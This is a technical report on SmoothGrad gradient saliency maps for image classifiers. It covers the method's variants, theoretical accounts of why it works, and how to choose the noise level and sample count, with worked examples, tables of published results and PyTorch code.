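| Function and input | Vanilla gradient | Expected gradient | Mean absolute gradient | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU at 0.1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| ReLU at −0.1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Two-ReLU summit, at 0.999 | 1 | 0.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $3x$, anywhere | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 |

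VarGrad returns 0 for the linear function, however steep it is, so a VarGrad map of a linear classifier would be blank. VarGrad also gives the same value on both sides of the ReLU's kink. Hooker and colleagues report that both variants did far better than plain SmoothGrad in their benchmark, and they left the explanation to future work. But the variants measure something other than the expected gradient, so their maps should carry their own names.

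According to Hooker and colleagues, the original publication never described SmoothGrad-Squared, but the authors' open-source code computes it by default. The current library from pair-code, the original authors' group, still has a `magnitude` option that squares the gradients and is on by default. MONAI, a medical imaging toolkit, has copied this option and the other defaults, 15% noise and 25 samples. Anyone who uses either library's default settings and reports "SmoothGrad" has probably reported SmoothGrad-Squared.

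### The experiments of 2017

Smilkov and colleagues tested the method on two networks, an Inception v3 classifier trained on ImageNet photographs and a small convolutional network for MNIST. They saw no way to score saliency maps against a ground truth, so they judged the maps by eye on two criteria. The first was visual coherence, or whether the highlights fall on the object rather than the background. The second was whether the maps for two objects in one photograph, such as a cat and a dog, highlight different places. To compare the two maps, they rescaled both, subtracted one from the other and coloured the result from blue to red.

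The SmoothGrad paper reports that, on inspection of a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad was consistently more coherent than the vanilla gradient and Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU during the backward pass, gave the sharpest maps in some cases but often failed, especially on images with a uniform background. SmoothGrad helped most on those images. In the paper's examples, it also seemed to separate two objects better than the other methods. Averaging over noisy copies of the input also improved the look of Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* accordingly defines SmoothGrad as a wrapper that averages any explanation method over noisy inputs.

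The last experiment in the SmoothGrad paper added noise to the images during training. This alone made the maps cleaner, and combining it with averaging afterwards gave the best-looking maps. Training with noise produces a different network, though, so the cleaner map explains the new network rather than one already in use.

All of this rests on how the maps looked to Smilkov and colleagues, who proposed the method. A map's appearance is some evidence that it is readable, but hardly any that it is correct. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the sharpening might have causes other than noisy gradients, such as random noise affecting some textures more than others.

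### Does SmoothGrad smooth the gradient?

In the following year, Seo and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, argued that it does not. They expanded the gradient at each noisy copy as a Taylor series around $x$ and averaged. Odd powers of the noise average to zero, and even powers remain. For one input the result is

$$G_\sigma(x) = f'(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} f'''(x) + \frac{\sigma^4}{8} f^{(5)}(x) + \cdots$$

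On this account, SmoothGrad returns the vanilla gradient plus a series of higher-order derivatives. Higher derivatives of a rough function are even rougher, so adding them would seem to make the result rougher than the vanilla gradient.

The series is correct for functions that are smooth enough, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Suppose the gradient is a wave, $f'(x) = \sin(kx)$. Each pair of further derivatives multiplies it by $-k^2$, and the terms add up to

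$$G_\sigma(x) = \sin(kx)\left(1 - \frac{k^2\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{k^4\sigma^4}{8} - \cdots\right) = e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}\,\sin(kx).$$

With $\sigma = 0.2$, a slow wave with $k = 2$ keeps 92% of its height, while a wave ten times as fast keeps 0.03%. The series is the convolution with a Gaussian written out term by term, and its higher-order terms cancel the fast fluctuations. It appears to add roughness only if we stop early. For the fast wave, the vanilla gradient plus the first correction would be −7 times the original.

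The theorem also doesn't cover the ReLU networks that motivated the method, because it assumes that the score has at least four continuous derivatives, and a ReLU network's score doesn't have even one everywhere. For the single ReLU at $x = 0.1$, all derivatives beyond the first are 0, so the series gives 1 for any noise level, but the true answer at $\sigma = 0.2$ is 0.69. The series depends only on the function's derivatives at $x$, so it doesn't account for the kink 0.1 away.

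Seo and colleagues state in a second theorem that VarGrad is independent of the gradient and depends only on higher derivatives. The independence from the gradient holds without any smoothness assumption, because adding a linear function to $f$ shifts every gradient sample by the same amount, which doesn't change the variance.

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) take the opposite view in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*. They describe SmoothGrad as mollification, a standard technique in analysis that smooths a rough function by convolving it with a narrow bump. Differentiating the mollified function gives the same result as mollifying the derivative, and they prove that the average over samples is an unbiased estimate of this result and converges to it as samples are added. Their formula also allows noise from a distribution other than the bump, with weights to correct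 for the difference. The choice of sampling distribution then affects how fast the average converges, but not the limit, which is set by the bump.

This agrees with the derivation above, but the proof contains a small error. Zhou and colleagues define a mollifier as having compact support, meaning that it is zero outside some bounded region, and then claim that the Gaussian meets this definition. It doesn't, because the Gaussian is positive everywhere. The error is harmless here because the four steps only require the Gaussian's tails to decay faster than $f$ grows.

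Agarwal and colleagues test the disagreement directly. They prove that if the gradient of $f$ is never longer than $g_{\max}$, the expected gradient changes by at most $g_{\max}/(2\sigma)$ per unit of distance between inputs, regardless of how many inputs there are. The vanilla gradient of a ReLU network has no such limit. Their constant is slightly too small when the gradient can change sign. For $f(x) = |x|$, the gradient is −1 or +1, and the expected gradient rises through zero with slope $0.80/\sigma$, which exceeds their bound of $0.5/\sigma$. Applying Stein's identity to the gradient gives a bound of $0.80\,g_{\max}/\sigma$ that always holds. With either constant, the expected gradient is a continuous function of the image, and doubling the noise level halves the bound on how fast it can change.

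So the mollification account is right about the expected gradient. Seo and colleagues are right about the narrower claim that SmoothGrad doesn't denoise the vanilla gradient at $x$, since it returns the gradient of another function, whose value at $x$ may differ from the network's. Zhou and colleagues overstate their case when they say that mollification explains why gradient smoothing works. It explains why the maps of two near-identical images become alike, but no theorem about convolution can show whether the smoothed model relies on the same pixels as the network.

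The title of Seo and colleagues' first theorem, "SmoothGrad Does Not Make Gradient Smooth", is also, in one sense, literally true of what people run. If we keep the same 25 noise draws and move $x$ slowly past the kink of a single ReLU, the average gradient climbs from 0 to 1 in 25 jumps of 0.04. With fresh draws at every point, it scatters around the smooth curve, by about 0.1 near the kink.

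## Choosing the noise level

Each noise level $\sigma$ defines a different smoothed model, so the choice of $\sigma$ determines which function the map explains. More noise removes more of the gradient's fluctuation but also makes the smoothed model differ more from the network, and taking more samples doesn't reduce that difference.

For example, suppose a score depends on two pixels through $f(a, b) = \sin(2a) + \sin(20b)$. Gaussian smoothing shrinks each wave by the factor from the previous section, so the expected gradient at $a = b = 0$ is $2e^{-2\sigma^2}$ for $a$ and $20e^{-200\sigma^2}$ for $b$.

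| Noise level | Score for pixel $a$ | Score for pixel $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 20.00 |
| 0.05 | 1.99 | 12.13 |
| 0.10 | 1.96 | 2.71 |
| 0.15 | 1.91 | 0.22 |
| 0.20 | 1.85 | 0.01 |

Without noise, $b$ looks ten times as important as $a$. At $\sigma = 0.15$ it looks about a ninth as important, and the order flips near $\sigma = 0.11$. All of these values are exact. If we change the pixels by a hundredth, $b$ moves the score more than $a$ does. If we change them by a third, the score rises and falls again with $b$ but rises steadily with $a$. Which row of the table is correct therefore depends on how large a change to the image we care about.

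### The 10–20% rule

The usual advice is to set $\sigma$ to between 10% and 20% of the range of input values. Smilkov and colleagues based this on maps of five gazelle photographs, which they made at several noise levels with Inception v3 and 50 noisy copies per map. Judged by eye, 10% to 20% seemed to balance the sharpness of the map with the structure of the photograph, though they noted that the ideal level depends on the input. This evidence is thin for a rule that software libraries now apply to any network by default.

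The rule is also ambiguous about which range to use. *NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2021) uses the range of the image being explained, while other papers use the range of the whole dataset. For a low-contrast photograph with values from 0.3 to 0.6, 15% noise means $\sigma = 0.045$ using the image's range, but $\sigma = 0.15$ using a dataset range of 1. If a paper reports only "15%", readers can't tell which $\sigma$ it used.

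On a scale from 0 to 1, noise of 0.15 is about 38 grey levels out of 255. A person sees a grainy photograph and still recognizes the gazelle. As a step through the space of images, though, it is large. A noise vector with $D$ independent entries has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{D}$, which for a 224 × 224 colour image is

$$0.15 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 58.$$

The noise has length 39 at 10% and 78 at 20%. Its length barely varies from draw to draw (the standard deviation at 15% is about 0.1), so at 15% practically all the noisy copies lie on a thin shell at distance 58 from the image. For comparison, the line test at the start of this report moved the image by 3.9, and an entirely black image is 388 from an entirely white one.

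A step of 58 needn't change the prediction. Because the noise points in a random direction, its component along any one fixed direction has a standard deviation of only $\sigma = 0.15$, so it rarely moves the image more than a few tenths in that direction. If the top class's lead over the runner-up were a linear function of the image and reached zero at a distance $d$, the prediction would change for a fraction $\Phi(-d/\sigma)$ of the noisy copies, which is 16% for $d = 0.15$ and 0.1% for $d = 0.45$.

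Deep networks aren't linear over such distances, so some effects of the noise don't cancel. In a patch of clear sky, for example, the ReLU of a first-layer edge detector receives 0 and returns 0. With noise, it receives a random value with standard deviation $s$, passes on only the positive half, and returns $0.4s$ on average. This happens all over the image, so the later layers receive something like a faint texture covering the whole photograph. If few of the training images were noisy, the network wasn't trained to ignore that texture, and its prediction may well change.

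### Noise that crosses the decision boundary

Bykov and colleagues report that noise of 10% to 20% lowers classification accuracy significantly, though they give no figure. They argue that if SmoothGrad only averaged out shattered gradients, it would not need noise large enough to change predictions, yet it seems to work best at those levels. They therefore hypothesize that the noise also moves some noisy copies of the input to the decision boundary, where the output is steepest, and that the map gets much of its signal there.

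This is plausible for class probabilities, because their gradient contains the factor $p(1-p)$. The gradient of a class score has no such factor. A linear score is equally steep everywhere, and a network's score may be steepest far from any boundary. A weaker version of the argument also covers scores. Where a score has saturated, only large noise reaches the region where it still rises. For a function that rises with slope 1 up to $x = 1$ and is flat beyond, the expected gradient at $x = 1.5$ is 0.006 with $\sigma = 0.2$ and 0.16 with $\sigma = 0.5$.

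The hypothesis suggested another way to bring image and boundary together, which is to move the boundary. NoiseGrad leaves the image alone and multiplies every weight of the network by its own random factor, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1. It then averages the maps of the resulting networks. Bykov and colleagues regard this as a crude approximation to sampling networks from a Bayesian posterior over the weights. They set the amount of weight noise by its effect on accuracy, through the relative accuracy drop

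$$\mathrm{AD}(\sigma) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{ACC}(\sigma) - \mathrm{ACC}(\infty)}{\mathrm{ACC}(0) - \mathrm{ACC}(\infty)},$$

where $\mathrm{ACC}(\infty)$ is the accuracy of guessing. They recommend a drop of about 5%. A network with ten equally common classes and an accuracy of 98.5% would go down to 94.1%.

FusionGrad combines the two kinds of noise. Bykov and colleagues fixed the input noise at 10% and then raised the weight noise until the joint drop reached 5%. They found that ten noisy images and ten noisy networks were enough.

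The tests used MNIST digits pasted onto unrelated CIFAR-10 photographs, so a good classifier should ignore the background. The results below are averages over 256 images, using a small ResNet. Localization is the share of the top-scoring pixels that fall inside a box around the digit. Faithfulness is the correlation between the summed scores of a random set of pixels and the change in the output when those pixels turn black. Sensitivity is the largest change in the map under slight changes to the image, so lower is better.

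| Method | Localization | Faithfulness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad, 20% noise | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.059 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.022 |
| FusionGrad | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.015 |

Both new methods give much steadier maps. Their lead over SmoothGrad in localization and faithfulness is small, and faithfulness has a standard deviation of about 0.15 across images. In a separate experiment on several architectures, localization improved as weight noise increased until accuracy had dropped by about 5%, then worsened. This fits the hypothesis, but it also fits a plain smoothing account in which too much noise breaks the network. NoiseGrad took about 7.5 times as long as SmoothGrad on a ResNet18, and its map describes an average over many altered networks.

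A direct test of the hypothesis for SmoothGrad requires almost no extra computation. The test splits the noisy copies into those the network still assigns to the original class and those it does not, then averages the gradients of each group separately. If the hypothesis is right, the copies near the decision boundary, where the original class leads or trails by a small margin, should have the largest gradients and dominate the map.

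### Noise outside the valid range

Large noise also produces values that no image can have. A black pixel with value 0 falls below 0 in half the copies. The group that described SmoothGrad as mollification based a method on this observation. They presented it first in a preprint, *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024), and then at NeurIPS in *AdaptGrad* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025). The formulas and figures here come from the preprint.

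Let the valid range run from $x_{\min}$ to $x_{\max}$ and let $\sigma = \alpha(x_{\max} - x_{\min})$. For an input value $x_i$, the share of noisy copies in which it leaves the range is

$$A_i = 1 - \frac12\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{x_{\max} - x_i}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right) + \frac12\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{x_{\min} - x_i}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right).$$

Adding normally distributed noise can push pixel values outside the valid range. With a range from 0 to 1 and noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.2$, a mid-grey value leaves the range in 1.2% of noisy copies, a value of 0.1 in 31%, and a black or white value in 50%. If all values were equally common, the average would be 16%. Zhou and colleagues measured 12.62% for 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 50 copies each. Every photograph had at least some values out of range, as expected with 150,528 values per photograph.

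They call $A_i$ the "inherent noise" of SmoothGrad, because more samples don't reduce it. To limit it, AdaptGrad gives every input value its own noise level, in proportion to its distance from the nearer end of the range:

$$\sigma_i = \frac{\min(|x_i - x_{\min}|,\ |x_i - x_{\max}|)}{\sqrt2\,\operatorname{erf}^{-1}\!\big(\tfrac{1+\gamma}{2}\big)}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a confidence level, intended to be the share of draws that stay inside the range. They recommend 0.95, which makes the denominator 2.24. This is stricter than intended, since a denominator of 1.96 would keep 95% of draws within the distance to the nearer end of the range, and 2.24 keeps 97.5%. A mid-grey value gets noise of 0.22, a value of 0.1 gets 0.045, and pure black and pure white get none. If all values are equally common, the average share of draws out of range falls from 16% to 1.4%. The rest of the procedure is the same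 as in SmoothGrad.

On ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues compared sparseness, which measures how far a map concentrates its score on few pixels.

| Network | Vanilla gradient | SmoothGrad | AdaptGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.542 | 0.533 | 0.561 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.555 | 0.542 | 0.562 |
| ResNet50 | 0.563 | 0.554 | 0.566 |

AdaptGrad also did better than SmoothGrad in most combinations with other methods, such as Integrated Gradients, and its maps show more detail in the example images. Two further checks used a small network trained on MNIST to test whether the maps behave abnormally. One gave 0.348 for both the vanilla gradient and AdaptGrad, and 0.363 for SmoothGrad. Zhou and colleagues count all of these as normal.

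These results don't show that out-of-range values caused the noise in SmoothGrad's maps, because AdaptGrad also adds less noise overall. If all pixel values are equally common, the root mean square of $\sigma_i$ is 0.13, compared with 0.20 for the version of SmoothGrad it was tested against, and the length of the noise vector falls from 78 to 50. A fair comparison would include SmoothGrad at 13%, which the preprint doesn't include. The MNIST result has the same problem. Most MNIST pixels are pure black, so AdaptGrad adds no noise to them, and its map should be close to the vanilla gradient whether or not the method is any good. Sparseness is also a doubtful measure of success, since a map can concentrate its score on the wrong pixels.

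I also question whether the valid range is the right limit. A copy with every value between 0 and 1 can still be a photograph covered in static, which is just as unlike the images the network was trained on. The noise now also depends on the image's brightness, so a large black area keeps most of its original fluctuation while grey areas are smoothed heavily. Zhou and colleagues concede that the method may retain more of the gradient's own noise, because the nearer end of the range limits $\sigma_i$ even when there is plenty of room on the other side.

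### Stability against closeness to the vanilla gradient

Two networks with the same architecture, trained on different photographs of the same kind, can produce quite different vanilla gradient maps for the same image. Smoothing makes the maps more alike but less faithful to the original gradients. *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2024) proves bounds on both effects.

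Their stability error measures how much a map can change when one training example changes. For a network trained by stochastic gradient descent whose step size at iteration $t$ is at most $\eta/t$, their bound for the expected gradient equals their bound for the vanilla gradient times

$$\left(\frac{K}{\sigma}\right)^{1/(\beta\eta + 1)},$$

where $K$ depends on the sizes of the weights, and $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient of the training loss can change as the weights change. If $\beta\eta = 1$, doubling the noise lowers the bound by 29%. If $\beta\eta = 9$, it lowers the bound by only 7%. For $\sigma$ below $K$ the factor exceeds 1, so the theorem promises an improvement only with enough noise.

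By fidelity, Ye and Farnia mean closeness to the vanilla gradient, which is a different thing from faithfulness to what the model uses. They bound the distance between the two maps by

$$\Lambda\,\sigma\sqrt{m},$$

with $m$ the number of input values and $\Lambda$ another constant that depends on the weights. Since $\sigma\sqrt{m}$ is the length of the noise vector, the bound amounts to the distance travelled times the fastest possible change of the gradient. The bound fails for ReLU networks, whose gradient jumps. For a single ReLU with weights of 1, the bound at $\sigma = 0.01$ is 0.01, but at $x = 0.001$ the expected gradient is 0.54 and the vanilla gradient is 1.

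The measurements don't depend on these assumptions. Ye and Farnia trained two ResNet50s on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared the two networks' maps of the same test images, using 15% noise and 100 copies. They measured structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. They also took the 500 highest-scoring pixels in each map and divided the number of shared pixels by the number in either set.

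| Pair of networks | SSIM, vanilla | SSIM, smoothed | Overlap, vanilla | Overlap, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, different training photographs | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| ResNet50, different training recipes | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| ResNet50 and Swin-T, a transformer | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.100 |

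An overlap of 0.122 means that the two maps share about 109 of their top 500 pixels, up from 57. By chance, they would share about 5. Smoothing nearly doubles the agreement, but almost four fifths of the top pixels still differ. Smoothing doesn't always help, though. SSIM didn't change for the last pair, and it fell from 0.268 to 0.242 when Ye and Farnia smoothed Integrated Gradients for the same two networks.

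As the noise increased, the raw distance between the two networks' maps kept falling, while each map's distance from its vanilla gradient kept rising. The raw distance can make large noise look better than it is, because fainter maps are closer together, and completely blank maps would be identical. The overlap of the top pixels doesn't have this problem.

Ye and Farnia conclude that the right $\sigma$ depends on the purpose. To explain why a particular network misclassified a husky as a wolf, one should use little noise, because the map must reflect that network, including its quirks. More noise is acceptable when using a network to learn which parts of a retina scan indicate anaemia, because the findings should hold if the network is retrained. I find this convincing, though two networks can agree because both have learned the same misleading shortcut.

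### Choosing the scale by frequency

The two-sine example extends to the whole class score if we treat the score as a sum of waves through image space. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, point out that the gradient multiplies each wave by its frequency, while noise damps high frequencies. Together they form a band-pass filter, which suppresses all but a middle range of frequencies. For a wave $\sin(kx)$ the combined factor is $k\,e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$, which is largest at $k = 1/\sigma$, a wavelength of $2\pi\sigma$. At 15% noise this wavelength is 0.94, while an all-black and an all-white image are 388 apart, so even a heavily smoothed map mostly reflects how the score varies over fairly short distances.

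This analysis is sound for the plain average of signed gradients, but Mehrpanah and colleagues mainly apply it to SmoothGrad-Squared, where the derivation has a gap. They treat the average of the squared gradients as if noise damped high frequencies in it too, but the square of a fast wave doesn't average to zero. For a gradient of $\sin(20x)$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, the signed average nearly vanishes, while the average square is 0.5, half the square's peak. In the two-pixel example, SmoothGrad-Squared would rank $b$ above $a$ at every noise level. So their proof doesn't establish that rankings under SmoothGrad-Squared can reverse as $\sigma$ changes, although their pictures show that real maps change a great deal.

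The gap affects their rule for choosing $\sigma$. They want the filter that best matches the frequencies present in the classifier, and measure the match by cosine similarity. For Gaussian noise this works out as

$$\text{similarity} \propto \sigma^{5/2}\;\mathbb E\big[(\nabla f)^2\big],$$

and they pick the $\sigma$ that maximizes it, for a dataset, an image or even a single pixel. For a linear score the average on the right is constant, so the similarity rises forever and there is no best level. The rule is easy to compute, but without the derivation it is a heuristic that looks for the point where squared gradients start to fall faster than $\sigma^{-5/2}$.

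Some upper limit is therefore necessary, and they take it from the predictive entropy, which is highest when the network gives all classes equal probability. One would expect entropy to climb towards its maximum as noise drowns the image. For a ResNet50 on ImageNet it climbed for a while and then fell, and on Food101, a set of photographs of dishes, it levelled off. Their explanation is that extreme inputs are unlike anything in training and also inflate the class scores, so the network becomes confident about static. They set the limit just before this happens and express all noise levels as fractions of it. (A level of 0.5 in their paper is thus half the limit, and not 50% of the value range. They also fade the image out as they add noise.)

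They tested the rule by deleting pixels in order from highest score to lowest and measuring how fast the predicted probability falls, where a lower result is better. For a vision transformer, the chosen scale improved SmoothGrad-Squared from 0.209 to 0.170. For a ResNet50 on ImageNet, it scored 0.187, worse than the 0.157 obtained with the usual 10%. Their alternative, SpectralLens, averages the squared gradients over all noise levels up to the limit, so no single level has to be chosen. It scored 0.149 on the transformer and 0.169 on the ResNet50. Neither rule is reliable enough to replace looking at maps from several noise levels.

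### Sweeping the noise level

The best approach is to compute maps at several noise levels and check whether the network still recognizes the image at each one.

1. **Choose the levels.** Start with 0, 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30% of the full range that the data format allows, so that all images get the same noise.

2. **Compute the map and track the prediction.** For each level, record the share of noisy copies that keep the original top class. The function below does both. For values from 0 to 1, `span` is 1; for normalized images it is a tensor with 1 divided by each channel's standard deviation.

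```python
def sweep(model, x, c, levels, span, n):
    draws = [torch.randn_like(x) for _ in range(n)]
    for a in levels:
        total, kept = torch.zeros_like(x), 0
        for e in draws:
            z = (x + a * span * e).requires_grad_(True)
            scores = model(z)[0]
            kept += int(scores.argmax() == c)
            g, = torch.autograd.grad(scores[c], z)
            total += g
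        yield a, kept / n, total / n
```

The function rescales the same draws for each noise level, so most of the difference between two maps comes from the level. If the share alone is hard to read, it helps to record the average class score and the entropy as well. Falling entropy at high noise doesn't mean the network has recovered, as the ResNet50 shows.

3. **Compare the maps.** Compute the correlation between each map and the next, and between each map and the vanilla gradient. Mehrpanah and colleagues shrink and flatten the maps and then take their cosine similarity, averaged over noise levels. This needs care with maps of absolute values, because two unrelated maps of absolute Gaussian noise already have a cosine similarity of 0.64. Subtracting each map's mean first removes the problem. In their data, how much the maps of an image changed across levels had no clear relation to the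 entropy of the prediction, so tracking one doesn't replace tracking the other.

4. **Repeat the sweep with fresh draws.** If two runs at the same level give clearly different maps, the difference is sampling error, and the comparison between levels has to wait until $n$ is larger. How large it must be depends on $\sigma$ too, which is a matter for the next section.

With too little noise, nearly all the noisy copies keep their class, and the map still resembles the vanilla gradient, with scattered bright pixels. The map also changes when the image changes imperceptibly, which is easy to check by adding noise of 0.01 to the image and running SmoothGrad again. If a regular grid remains at every noise level, the architecture is probably the cause and more noise won't help.

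With too much noise, the network no longer assigns many of the noisy copies to the original class, and the average score for that class drops. Fine detail disappears from the map, and the highlights may spread beyond the object or move off it. One way to test how much of the map still comes from the photograph is to run SmoothGrad on a plain grey image, using fresh noise at the same level. If the two maps correlate strongly, the photograph's map mostly shows how the network responds to noise.

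Between these extremes there is often a range of levels at which most copies keep their class and neighbouring maps agree. I would take the lowest level in that range, because it stays closest to the network. There is no established threshold for "most". The 5% figure from Bykov and colleagues applies to weight noise and to accuracy over a dataset, so it can't simply carry over to noisy copies of one image. But if three copies in ten have lost their class, three tenths of the averaged gradients come from images the network classifies as something else.

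For some images, the map keeps changing as the noise increases, until the prediction fails. It is then better to show maps at two or three noise levels side by side than to pick the one that looks most convincing. Each map should be labelled with the share of noisy copies that kept their class at that level.

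## Choosing the number of samples

SmoothGrad's average slowly approaches the expected gradient as the sample count $n$ grows. Halving the error takes four times as many forward and backward passes. The error also depends on the network. If the network's gradients shatter, the usual 20 to 50 samples can leave more noise than signal in the map.

### The error of an average

Write $g_k = \nabla f(x+\epsilon_k)$ for the gradient at the $k$-th noisy copy. The sampling error is the average of the $n$ deviations $g_k - G_\sigma(x)$. Its squared length expands into products of pairs of deviations. The copies are independent and each deviation has mean zero, so products of two different copies vanish on average, which leaves

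$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat M - G_\sigma\|^2 = \frac{V}{n}, \qquad V = \mathbb E\,\|g - G_\sigma\|^2.$$

The typical error is therefore $\sqrt{V/n}$. By the same argument, the score of a single input value has variance $\operatorname{Var}[g_i]/n$. The numerator is VarGrad, which the `smoothgrad` function above returns as its third output. Dividing that output by $n-1$ and taking the square root gives a standard error for every entry of the map, with no extra gradient evaluations.

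For the single ReLU at $x = 0.1$ with $\sigma = 0.2$, the gate is open in 69% of copies, so one gradient sample has a variance of $0.69 \times 0.31 = 0.21$. With 50 copies, the standard error is 0.065, and the average falls between 0.56 and 0.82 in about 19 runs out of 20. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of that takes 5,000 copies.

The effect on a ranking can be worse. In the two-pixel example $\sin(2a) + \sin(20b)$, the exact scores at $\sigma = 0.15$ are 1.91 for $a$ and 0.22 for $b$. The gradient for $b$ varies between −20 and 20 from copy to copy, so with 50 copies its score has a standard error of 2.0. In about a third of runs, $b$ ranks above $a$, even though its exact score is about a ninth as large. Using 5,000 copies reduces the standard error to 0.2.

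The number of samples needed also depends on the noise level. At $\sigma = 0.05$, the score for $b$ is 12.13, and 50 copies estimate it to within about 1.3, or 10%. Raising the noise to 0.15 removes nearly all of the expected gradient for $b$ but makes the individual samples more variable. In general, more noise shrinks the quantity being estimated faster than it shrinks the samples, so a larger $\sigma$ usually needs a larger $n$.

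### How shattering raises the cost

For a whole map, the error only means something relative to the size of the expected gradient. The correlation between gradients at two noisy copies determines this ratio. Define it as

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb E[g_1 \cdot g_2]}{\mathbb E\,\|g\|^2} = \frac{\|G_\sigma\|^2}{\mathbb E\,\|g\|^2}.$$

The second equality holds because the two copies are independent. If all gradients have about the same length, $\rho$ is their average cosine similarity, which for signed maps is nearly the same as their correlation across pixels. Since $V = \mathbb E\|g\|^2 - \|G_\sigma\|^2$, we get

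$$V = r\,\|G_\sigma\|^2, \qquad r = \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

So $r$ is the ratio of noise to signal in a single gradient, and averaging reduces it to $r/n$.

In a space with many dimensions, the error also points almost at right angles to $G_\sigma$, as long as the noise is spread over many directions. For example, with $r/n = 2$ and noise spread evenly over 1,000 directions, the part of the error that lies along $G_\sigma$ has a standard deviation of only 4% of the length of $G_\sigma$. By Pythagoras, the estimate has squared length of about $\|G_\sigma\|^2(1 + r/n)$, and its cosine similarity to the expected gradient is

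$$\cos(\hat M, G_\sigma) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r/n}}.$$

The values of $\rho$ below are illustrative and don't come from measurements of any network.

| $\rho$ | $n = 20$ | $n = 50$ | $n = 200$ | $n = 1{,}000$ | Samples for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 83 |
| 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 920 |
| 0.001 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 9,200 |

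At $\rho = 0.01$ and $n = 50$, the squared length of the noise in the average is twice that of the expected gradient. When $\rho$ is small, the number of samples needed is roughly proportional to $1/\rho$.

Shattering increases the number of samples needed because it lowers the correlation between gradients. In the rough model from the first section, the gradient correlation $\rho$ in a plain network is $q^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers and $q$ is the share of open gates that two inputs have in common in each layer. With 24 layers and $q = 0.9$, $\rho$ is 0.08, and it takes about 110 samples to reach a similarity of 0.95. With $q = 0.8$, it takes about 2,000.

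The correlation from the line test is no substitute for $\rho$, because the line test moves the image by only 3.9. Two independent noisy copies of a 224 × 224 image at 15% noise are about 82 apart, and their gradients will usually be less alike. But $\rho$ is easy to estimate from a pilot run, again using only what `smoothgrad` returns:

```python
ratio = (mean ** 2).sum() / mean_sq.sum()
rho = (n * ratio - 1) / (n - 1)
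```

The `ratio` is the squared length of the average gradient divided by the average squared length of the sampled gradients. If the gradients had nothing in common, it would be about $1/n$, so the second line corrects for this. With 50 copies, a ratio of 0.03 means $\rho \approx 0.01$, and a ratio of 0.02 means the pilot detected no common signal.

### Comparing two half-averages

A more direct check is to split the copies into two halves, average each half separately and compare the results. Each half-average contains $n/2$ samples, so its noise-to-signal ratio is $2r/n$. The two errors are independent and nearly at right angles to each other, so the cosine similarity between the halves is

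$$c \approx \frac{1}{1 + 2r/n}.$$

Solving for $r/n$ and inserting it into the previous formula gives the quality of the full average:

$$\cos(\hat M, G_\sigma) \approx \sqrt{\frac{2c}{1+c}}.$$

The expression under the root is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to work out the reliability of a whole questionnaire from the agreement between its two halves.

The full average is always more similar to the expected gradient than its two halves are to each other. If the halves have a similarity of 0.5, the full average has a similarity of 0.82 to the expected gradient. For the full average to reach 0.95, the halves must have a similarity of 0.82, and for it to reach 0.99, they must have a similarity of 0.96. With $\rho = 0.01$ and 50 copies, the test would give $c = 0.20$ and an estimated quality of 0.58, which is consistent with the table.

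```python
def half_test(model, x, c, sigma, n, batch):
    halves = []
    for _ in range(2):
        total, left = torch.zeros_like(x), n // 2
        while left > 0:
            m = min(batch, left)
            noise = torch.randn(m, *x.shape[1:], device=x.device)
            z = (x + sigma * noise).requires_grad_(True)
            g, = torch.autograd.grad(model(z)[:, c].sum(), z)
            total += g.sum(0, keepdim=True)
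            left -= m
        halves.append(total / (n // 2))
    a, b = halves
    cos = (a * b).sum() / (a.norm() * b.norm())
    return (a + b) / 2, cos
```

If the similarity $c$ is too low, we can use it to estimate how many samples we need. The noise-to-signal ratio is $r = n(1-c)/(2c)$, and a quality of 0.95 requires about $9.3\,r$ samples. The passes already made still count, so we can add new samples to the old sums. If $c$ is close to zero or negative, the estimate of $r$ is useless, so it is better to quadruple $n$ and test again. Checking after every few samples and stopping at the first success makes it more likely that we stop because of a lucky draw, so it is safer to check only when $n$ has doubled.

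The test has to use signed maps, before taking absolute values, capping outliers or rescaling. Two unrelated noise maps have a similarity of 0.64 once their absolute values are taken, and the test would convert that to a quality of 0.88. The halves also need different random draws, because they will agree perfectly if the code resets the random seed before each half.

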